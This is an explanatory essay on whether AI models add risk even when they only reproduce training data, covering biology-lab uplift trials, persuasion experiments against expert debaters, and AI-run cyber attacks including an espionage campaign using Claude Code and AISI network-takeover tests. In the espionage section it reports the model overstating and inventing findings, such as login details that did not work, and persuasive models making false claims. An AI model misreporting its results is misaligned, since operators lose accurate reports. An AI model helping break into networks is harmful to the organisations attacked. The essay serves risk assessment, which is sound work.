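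The models appeared to help most with growing cells, a routine technique with many written guides and videos. Participants easily got step-by-step instructions for it, which a model can give mostly by repeating public information. There was no apparent benefit for assembling DNA, which required participants to choose among particular fragments. The models had to work out an answer for the case at hand, and they often gave wrong sequences and materials. These results suggest that reproduced knowledge can help people.

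Even so, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

### Why good answers may not become good experiments

In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera argues that a project fails if any one of its steps fails. A model helps with research and planning, but most of the remaining steps are physical. Seven steps with a 50% chance of success each give an overall chance below 1%. If a model raised three of those steps to 70%, the overall chance would be only about 2%. Raising all seven to 70% would bring it to about 8%.

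This calculation multiplies average success rates, which understates what the most capable people can do if those who succeed at one difficult step are more likely to succeed at another. Results from the laboratory trial suggest that they are. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, about two people in each group would have done both, but at least four in one group and five in the other did.

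The participants may also have failed because the models gave them wrong advice. Joe Torres, who co-authored the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' conversations by SecureBio and RAND, found the same problem and concluded that tacit knowledge wasn't the only barrier. Better models will help only a little if the participants failed because they lacked manual skill, but could help a lot if they failed because they followed bad instructions. The analysis also reports that the models' advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026, with a 2026 model choosing the right DNA fragments and method where an older one had chosen wrongly. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would show how much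 the more accurate advice helps novices in the laboratory.

Participants may also have used the models badly. About 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. But people who used the models more weren't clearly more successful at growing cells. Their odds of success were somewhat higher, though the uncertainty interval included both a harmful effect and a large benefit.

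### Tasks on a computer

Language models made a much larger difference when the tasks involved no physical work. Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer, including the Virology Capabilities Test, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices had only the internet, and others also had several mid-2025 models. The researchers report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four sets with expert results, novices with models beat experts who had the internet.

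The size of this effect is less certain than the interval suggests. Only ten people, none with a science background, did the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47 did the programming tasks, usually one each. Everyone knew which condition they were in, and most of the people doing written tasks earned an hourly wage with no reward for good answers, so they may have put less effort into hard questions when they had no model. The paper also describes a roughly fourfold gain on one test as the most extreme case, so 4.16 can't be a simple average of the gains on each test. It may be an odds ratio, which would correspond to a rise from, say, 10% to 32%.

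Even so, an effect this large is hard to explain away. The people without models had the same public information and plenty of time, and they still did far worse. A model does help people answer difficult questions more than the internet alone does.

The result also shows why such tests can overstate uplift in a laboratory. When a model can answer a test question by itself, the user only has to pass the answer on, whereas in a laboratory someone still has to do the experiment. Models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. Novices with models scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while newer models score 55–61% without a human.

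### Developers' thresholds

AI developers publish safety frameworks that call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of dangerous capability. In 2025, Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop biological weapons. Anthropic called this a precaution. OpenAI and Google also strengthened their safeguards that year, for the same reason according to Hindustan Times.

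These are the companies' own judgements, and none is a finding that a model has enabled an attack. In 2026 the companies said that chatbot answers don't enable real-world harm. That statement is compatible with these judgements only if it means that harm is unlikely, because a company that can't rule out significant uplift doesn't have the evidence to say there is none. The models' safeguards may also have limited effect, since 89.6% of participants in the computer-based study reported little difficulty getting relevant information despite them.

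Whether a trial can rule out uplift depends on how much uplift would matter. A trial can exclude effects above the upper end of its confidence interval, which was 6.9 percentage points for the laboratory trial's main outcome. In METR's post, one of the trial's co-authors gives 15 points as an example of a larger effect that a future trial might find. The trial is good evidence against an effect that large, at least for novices who used mid-2025 models on these tasks. It can't exclude an effect of 5 points, which might be unacceptable if success could start a pandemic.

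The same author says the result surprised most experts and forecasters and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. He also warns that the trial tested only novices and may underestimate what people can do in the real world, where they have longer to learn how to use a model. A team of trained biologists would already have much of the skill the novices lacked, so its uplift could be larger or smaller. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. METR proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the scores developers can measure in days still predict what people can do in a laboratory.

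## Persuasion: what training data supplies and what speed adds

A model that changes people's minds is persuasive even if it reproduces its arguments from training data. A persuasive message can take effect when people read it, whereas a laboratory protocol has no effect until someone carries it out. Critics who raise the reproduction objection can still question why the model succeeds and whether people with the same arguments could do as well.

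### Persuasive writing in the training data

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she opposes a charge for driving into the city because her mother, a nurse, drives to night shifts. The training data probably contains traffic figures from cities with such charges, arguments for exempting night workers, and many online disputes about the charges. It almost certainly doesn't contain a reply to this woman at this point in the conversation, so a search of the data could find all the facts and arguments in the model's reply without finding the reply itself. The model has to pick out the facts that bear on night shifts and fit them to what she said, which is a modest kind of generalization.

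Jones and Bergen's (2024) review of research on AI persuasion, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, lists persuasive language in the training data as one of several reasons why models might persuade people. Others include the breadth of a model's knowledge, the speed and low cost of its writing, and training that rewards it for changing minds. Jones and Bergen assume, surely correctly, that some of the training data was written to persuade, but they don't estimate how much.

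There is very little direct evidence on how much persuasive writing training data contains. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It used language models to sort samples of public training data by political leaning, excluding collections of code and mathematics. On average, 5.4% of the documents used to train base models leaned left or right, compared with about 2.5% of those used in later training. A few percent of a corpus of trillions of tokens is still more political writing than anyone could read in a lifetime. But political leaning is an imperfect measure of persuasion, because it would count a slanted news report that wasn't meant to persuade and might miss an advertisement or a charity appeal.

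Ceron and colleagues also found that the positions models took on eight policy issues correlated strongly (0.88) with the balance of opinion in their training data. This suggests that models get many of their opinions from that data, but the correlation doesn't measure how well they argue for those opinions.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tested the effect of adding persuasive writing to a model's training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conspiracy websites, which stopped it from refusing requests to be persuasive, and then on claims paired with arguments for them. The 835 American participants read short texts on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation. The version trained on arguments changed their attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than the version trained only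 on conspiracy websites. Teaching it to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments added almost nothing. No study described here removed persuasive writing from a corpus and retrained a model without it.

This is weak evidence that persuasive text makes an ordinary model more persuasive. The baseline was a model that had just been trained to imitate conspiracy websites, so part of the gain may have come from undoing that training. GPT-4's texts also did no better than a neutral text, so the experiment may be a poor guide to what models can do in conversation.

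### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three much larger experiments, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

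| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in training | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.50 |
| Sending the best of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.63 |
| Further training on successful conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |
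| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.94–3.60 |

The first row combines the effects of a larger model and more training text, so it can't show the effect of more text alone. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed in their later training, whose contents OpenAI hasn't published. The researchers trained another model to predict which draft reply would change the person's opinion most, and used it to choose replies. Choosing replies this way made an 8-billion-parameter Llama about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

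Further training on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no clear effect, which conflicts with the gain Dalmiere and colleagues reported. The models in the larger study had already learned to hold ordinary conversations, so they may have benefited less from examples.

Some of these differences can't come from the training data, because a model's training is the same whichever prompt it gets. The prompt to use facts and evidence was 27% more effective than the basic one (10.60 points against 8.34). Prompts based on other theories of persuasion were less effective than the evidence prompt. The prompts to appeal to the person's moral values and to begin by drawing out their views were also less effective than the basic prompt.

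Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues suspected that the amount of information mattered most, so they had GPT-4o count the checkable factual claims in the conversations. Its counts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across experimental conditions, and 75% among models post-trained by their developers.

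The researchers assigned the prompts at random, but not the number of claims. A prompt that asks for evidence may also make replies longer, more confident or more relevant, and any of these could persuade people. The estimated correlation between claims and persuasion across prompts was 0.76, but its 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99.

Newer models may supply even more information. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the same persuasion prompt on 60 of the same issues and counted 2.0 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the earlier experiments. The difference probably comes from the newer model, though the two studies weren't a controlled comparison.

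### AI against expert persuaders

A model that supplies a lot of information might still be less persuasive than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy issues with either a person or one of several AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, without being told which. The researchers told the models to use facts and evidence, the best strategy from the earlier study, and compared these participants with a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

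The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to elite debaters. The 87 tournament winners were the best of 1,154 people who had competed on the same task. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten issues and had about eight hours of paid research time. The best performers could win up to £1,000, on top of a bonus for each conversation.

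| Persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the coached debaters with the AI models in the same experiment, while the other rows use an average over three experiments. The uncoached debaters trailed the AI models in their own experiment by 6.0 points.

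Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only about a point, which could be due to chance.

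Even the best individuals seem to have been less persuasive than the AI. The highest estimate for any one person was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's.

### Holding the AI to human speed

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to write each one. The AI wrote 294 words per message and began replying in under a second. It therefore had far higher throughput, the amount of usable output produced in a given time. In the second experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues added a version of the AI that wrote about 55 words per message and waited about 92 seconds before sending each one.

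The slowed AI's lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6), while the full-speed AI led them by 4.1. Both versions used the same models with the same training data, so that data can't explain the difference between them.

The slowed AI's conversations had about as many exchanges as the full-speed AI's, but it could put less into each one. The AI wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation at full speed and 350 when slowed, estimated by multiplying average message length by average number of exchanges. Factual claims fell from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much.

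The researchers conclude that the AI's advantage probably comes from providing more information. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. This association is strong, but two details of the results complicate it.

First, the experiment changed message length and waiting time together, so people may have found the long messages convincing or may have lost interest during the waits. Sending long messages slowly would help separate these explanations.

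Second, the number of claims doesn't fully explain the tie. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, so the coached debaters must have made only four or five. The slowed AI made about 12 and did no better. When the paper's regression includes the slowed AI, humans also come out 1.4 points ahead of AI at the same number of claims, although the interval just includes zero. The debaters may have chosen their claims better or made better use of arguments that don't depend on checkable facts.

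Experiments on conspiracy theories also suggest that making more claims isn't always more persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had models argue with 2,193 Americans, most of whom firmly believed a conspiracy theory. In the first of two experiments, the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. Asking the model to be brief halved its words and cut its claims from 26 to 18, with no detectable loss of effect. When the model was told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. In the second experiment, a single message written for the individual had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

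So evidence or reasoning seems to be necessary, but a model may need only enough to include what matters to the person. The first experiment could reliably detect only losses of more than about half the effect, so brevity may have reduced the effect by less than that. Even the brief version wrote nearly 600 words per conversation, well above what the slowed AI wrote in the political experiment.

### Whether the claims have to be true

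Accuracy mattered surprisingly little to persuasion. The number of accurate claims explained 75% of the variation between groups, while the total number of claims explained 89%. People could also hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with the feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

In the earlier study, 81% of the models' claims were accurate overall, but the most persuasive settings tended to lower accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, and it was no more persuasive than when it was given the ordinary instruction to use facts. But its share of false claims rose by only 2.5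 points, so this was a weak test.

The model may have invented its false claims or reproduced them from false web pages; neither study traced the claims to their sources. If invented claims persuade as well as true ones, a model could persuade people even when its training data contains no facts that support its case. That would be worrying, but it would also mean that some of the persuasion may involve less reproduction than the reproduction objection assumes.

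### If every fact was in the corpus

If researchers searched the training data and found all 37 claims from a typical conversation, the model's facts would not be new, but the debaters could read public sources too. By the second experiment, they had done about 16 hours of paid research and preparation on issues of their own choice, and had seen what the AI would have said in their place. They still lost to the AI when it ran at full speed. Finding the facts in the training data would therefore not remove the AI's advantage, because the debaters don't seem to have lacked access to the facts.

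The training data still matters. A model that knew nothing about British policy would have little to say about it, however fast it wrote, and the conspiracy experiment shows how much the effect shrinks without evidence. Costello and colleagues think the AI's advantage may lie in its breadth, because no one person knows the counterevidence to every theory a believer might name. They suggest people might do about as well if they could supply comparable evidence. In their second experiment, participants who said they had already heard many counterarguments changed their minds about as much as the others. This is consistent with familiar arguments still having an effect, though the researchers didn't check whether the AI used the ones participants had heard.

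The objection does weaken the claim that these models have discovered new ways to persuade, or that they understand people better than skilled persuaders do. At human length and speed, the AI matched the coached debaters, who are among the best in the world, but did not outperform them.

The test conditions may also have exaggerated the advantage of speed. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human messages, and prevented persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers could respond much faster than the debaters did, and might close some of the gap.

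### Effects outside the study

Participants can change a rating on a scale at no cost, so Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also tested whether the AI could get people to give money. In the fourth experiment, participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

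The experiment had no slowed version of the AI, so nobody knows whether speed explains this result too. The researchers cite earlier work in which information-dense conversations were less effective at prompting political action, and they told Claude to concentrate on what a donation would achieve. The amounts were also small, and canvassers may not be at their best in text chat.

The effects mostly faded. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the same issues again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

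The effect decayed more slowly in other studies, which covered shorter periods. In the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Costello and colleagues report that reductions in conspiracy belief in their earlier work lasted almost unchanged for two months. Changes in beliefs about whether an event happened may last longer than changes in opinions on policy, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. None of them shows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

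*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent makes it less persuasive. In the conspiracy experiment, telling participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds had no detectable effect, but the experiment could have missed a moderate one.

In all the experiments, paid online volunteers had text conversations with strangers. A friend or doctor may have an advantage over a stranger, and speaking face to face may favour people over machines. Attention is probably the greatest limit. In the policy experiments against human persuaders, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and few people would spend that long discussing policy with a chatbot that had approached them. If people stopped reading after a sentence or two, the AI would have little chance to use its speed within a conversation, though it could still hold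 many conversations at once.

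## When speed, cost and number of attempts change the risk

In the persuasion experiments, holding the AI to human speed and length removed its lead over the coached debaters, even though its training data stayed the same. Other kinds of misuse may depend on speed in a similar way. Even if the reproduction objection is entirely correct and a model never produces anything new, the model can still increase the risk by letting people try known methods much more often.

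### Attempts and successes

If someone makes n attempts and each succeeds with probability p, then

expected successes = n × p

In an invented example, a skilled person makes 40 attempts a day and succeeds at 2% of them, which gives 0.8 successes a day. A model makes 10,000 attempts a day and succeeds at 0.5%, which gives 50. The model's success rate is a quarter of the person's, but it has over 60 times as many successes a day. Its success rate would have to fall below 0.008% before the person had more.

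Sometimes one success is all an attacker needs. As in the programming test of talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 1% chance each time, this is about 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300.

These calculations rely on three assumptions, the first being that attempts are independent. An average success rate of 1% could mean that attacks on every target succeed 1% of the time, or that attacks on one target in 100 always succeed and attacks on the rest never do. In the second case, attacking the same target 100 times is no better than attacking it once, though an attacker who doesn't care which target they breach can try 100 different ones instead. Earlier attempts can also help later ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money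 by building on the progress of a different model that had attacked the same system earlier.

The second assumption is that failures are cheap. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, alerts the defenders and ends the campaign with probability d, and otherwise changes nothing. Even with unlimited attempts, the chance of succeeding before the campaign ends is only

p / (p + d)

If p is 0.5% and d is 5%, this is 9%. If d is 0.05%, it is 91%.

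The third assumption is that the attacker can tell which attempts succeeded. Suppose the model that makes 10,000 attempts also reports success in 5% of its failed attempts. It will report about 50 real successes and 500 false ones. If a person needs ten minutes to check each report, checking them all will take over 90 hours. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes search largely avoided this problem because Lean could check a finished proof.

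### An espionage campaign

Attacks on computers often meet these conditions, since software can repeat an attack cheaply and a stolen password either works or doesn't. In October 2025, Ben Dewar-Powell, security chief of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, predicted that attack campaigns that had taken weeks could take hours and run in parallel. He said this would "completely change the economics", according to The Independent's *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'*.

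A month later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a campaign of roughly this kind and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

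Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, at times carrying out several operations per second. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

If attackers' time limits how many attacks they can run, cutting their share of the work to 10–20% would let them run five to ten times as many. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gives a similar estimate in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He says the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. Neither estimate seems to include building the software that coordinated Claude, which Klein calls the hardest part of the system.

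The group mostly used existing methods. It relied overwhelmingly on open-source security-testing tools and wrote code to connect them to Claude. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* raises the reproduction objection, saying that the AI still needed human input because it "can only copy". If Anthropic's account is right, copying existing methods was enough to break into several organizations.

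Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained login details that didn't work. It presented public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside experts criticized how little evidence Anthropic had published. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said that the report gave defenders no technical traces to look for and that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". CyberScoop also quotes Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, as pointing out that nobody outside knew which tasks AI had sped up and which ordinary tools could have done as well. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared technical traces privately. BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese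 spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks* reports that the Chinese embassy in the US denied involvement.

Easterly's criticism matters more for estimating the effect of scale. Nobody can say how much of the tenfold saving came from Claude without knowing what the same group could have done with ordinary automation. Anthropic is also the main source for the claim and has an interest in showing that its model is powerful. Beaumont's point about existing detections gives reason to expect that well-defended organizations will catch such attacks, but it doesn't reduce the danger to organizations without those defences. *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China* (Uren, 2025) argues that the innovation was the coordinating software, so ordinary tools are what one would expect.

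### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Controlled tests give better estimates of success rates than a single campaign. AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first complete attack by a model, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives later results.

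| Model | Date of results | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |

AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 runs, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Ten runs are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker who can repeat the attack freely doesn't need a high rate. At a 30% success rate, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success.

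The average cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by p, the probability that an attempt succeeds. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a full-length run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. A model that cost the same per run and succeeded 30% of the time would cost about $280 per success. An expert earning $100 an hour would cost $2,000 for 20 hours of work.

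A low price per attempt doesn't help much if the model always gets stuck before the end. DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose parameters anyone can download, cost only about $1.19 per run, so $1,000 would pay for more than 800 attempts. But it completed fewer steps on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older and weaker model than Opus 4.6.

The simulation leaves out much of what makes a real attack difficult. The model starts with access to the network, which contains deliberate weaknesses. No one defends the network, and setting off alerts carries no penalty, so d in the formula above is zero. AISI therefore says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

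In December 2026, AISI reported results from a harder simulation, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted route through the network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that weren't interrupted, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost per success of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

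Zero Energy also gives a reason to think that some of what these models do is new. AISI says they carried out "original and experimental security research", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). They had no internet access during the test, though they could have combined techniques from their training data. The simulation had automated protection but still no human defenders, and a setup error gave the models more starting access than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

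### The wider assessment

According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI, mostly to scale up the preparatory stages of attacks. This supports the view that volume matters even without new methods.

TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* also quotes the report as saying that "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been reported". Black Hat MEA's *What cyber practitioners should take from the world's biggest AI risk review* says one reason was that models lost track of long operations and couldn't recover from simple errors without help. But the report appeared in February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack. That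 explanation no longer fits the best models, at least on networks without human defenders. By September, Google was describing hackers whose agents automated large parts of their intrusions, according to Morris's *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks*.

### When more attempts add little

**Physical work and scarce materials.** A model can write a thousand laboratory plans while a person carries out one. If computer work takes up a share s of a project's time, making that work instant speeds up the project by a factor of only

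1 / (1 − s)

With s at 30%, the factor is about 1.4. In the laboratory trial with novices, the participants still had to grow the cells themselves.

Scarce materials set a firmer limit on the number of attempts. A group with enough material for three attempts can make only three, however many plans it has. But if better advice raised the chance of success from 5% to 10% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in three attempts would rise from 14% to 27%. For such a project, evidence about the quality of a model's advice matters more than evidence about the model's speed.

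**Failures that alert the target.** Uren argues that occasional mistakes hardly matter to ransomware gangs or to states that steal trade secrets from many companies, because they can move on to another victim. A spy agency that wants one leader's secrets cannot switch targets, and a clumsy attempt may alert the target. Uren therefore expects Western agencies, which concentrate on specific targets, to gain less from automated attacks than China or North Korea.

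**Correlated errors.** If a model fails because it lacks a necessary skill, it will probably keep failing. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy seem to fit this pattern, because newer models succeeded every time under the same conditions. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports testing the model on real software and hardware. Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges but none in the most difficult category.

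A few failures can't show that the chance of success is zero. Even 100 failures in 100 independent attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. Testers who want to rule out a danger from many cheap attempts have to make many attempts themselves, or show that the failures have a common cause that repetition won't remove.

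Defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. But they may have to protect most targets to offset a large increase in attempts. In the earlier example, the model had 50 successes a day and the person had 0.8. If defenders made 90% of the targets immune, the model would still have five a day. Defenders would have to protect more than 98% of the targets to bring the model down to the person's level.

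Defenders also have to fix the weaknesses they find. The Independent reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, worries that AI will reveal more weaknesses than organizations can deal with, and that organizations unable to use it for defence will suffer most. ComplexDiscovery's *2026 AI safety report flags escalating threats* says defenders also lack standard ways to check the quality of AI security tools. Attackers can tolerate a tool that often fails more easily than companies can, because companies have to make sure that a repair doesn't break their own systems.

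Defenders may get access to the best models first. AISI found that the leading downloadable models trailed the best commercial ones by four to seven months on its cyber tests. That gives defenders some time to prepare before attackers can run similar models without a developer watching for misuse, but not enough for a company that takes a year to replace vulnerable software.

### Deciding which case applies

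The following steps help judge whether a model that produces nothing new still adds to a particular risk:

1. Check whether the harm requires something new. If it does, evidence of reproduction lowers the estimate of risk, unless someone could find the missing part by cheap trial and error.
2. Find the slowest or scarcest step, such as laboratory work, and count how many attempts can get past it. The number the model can start doesn't matter.
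3. Measure the success rate against realistic defences, both by repeating attempts on the same target and by trying different ones. If a target that resists once always resists, count targets instead of attempts.
4. Estimate the cost of a failure and its chance of ending the campaign. If that chance is much higher than the chance of success, more attempts on the same target will add little.
5. Work out how the attacker would recognize a success. If a person has to check every result, that person's time limits the useful number of attempts.
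6. Multiply the remaining attempts by the success rate, allowing for what defenders will have fixed by then. Do the same for the same people using ordinary software without the model, and compare the two results.
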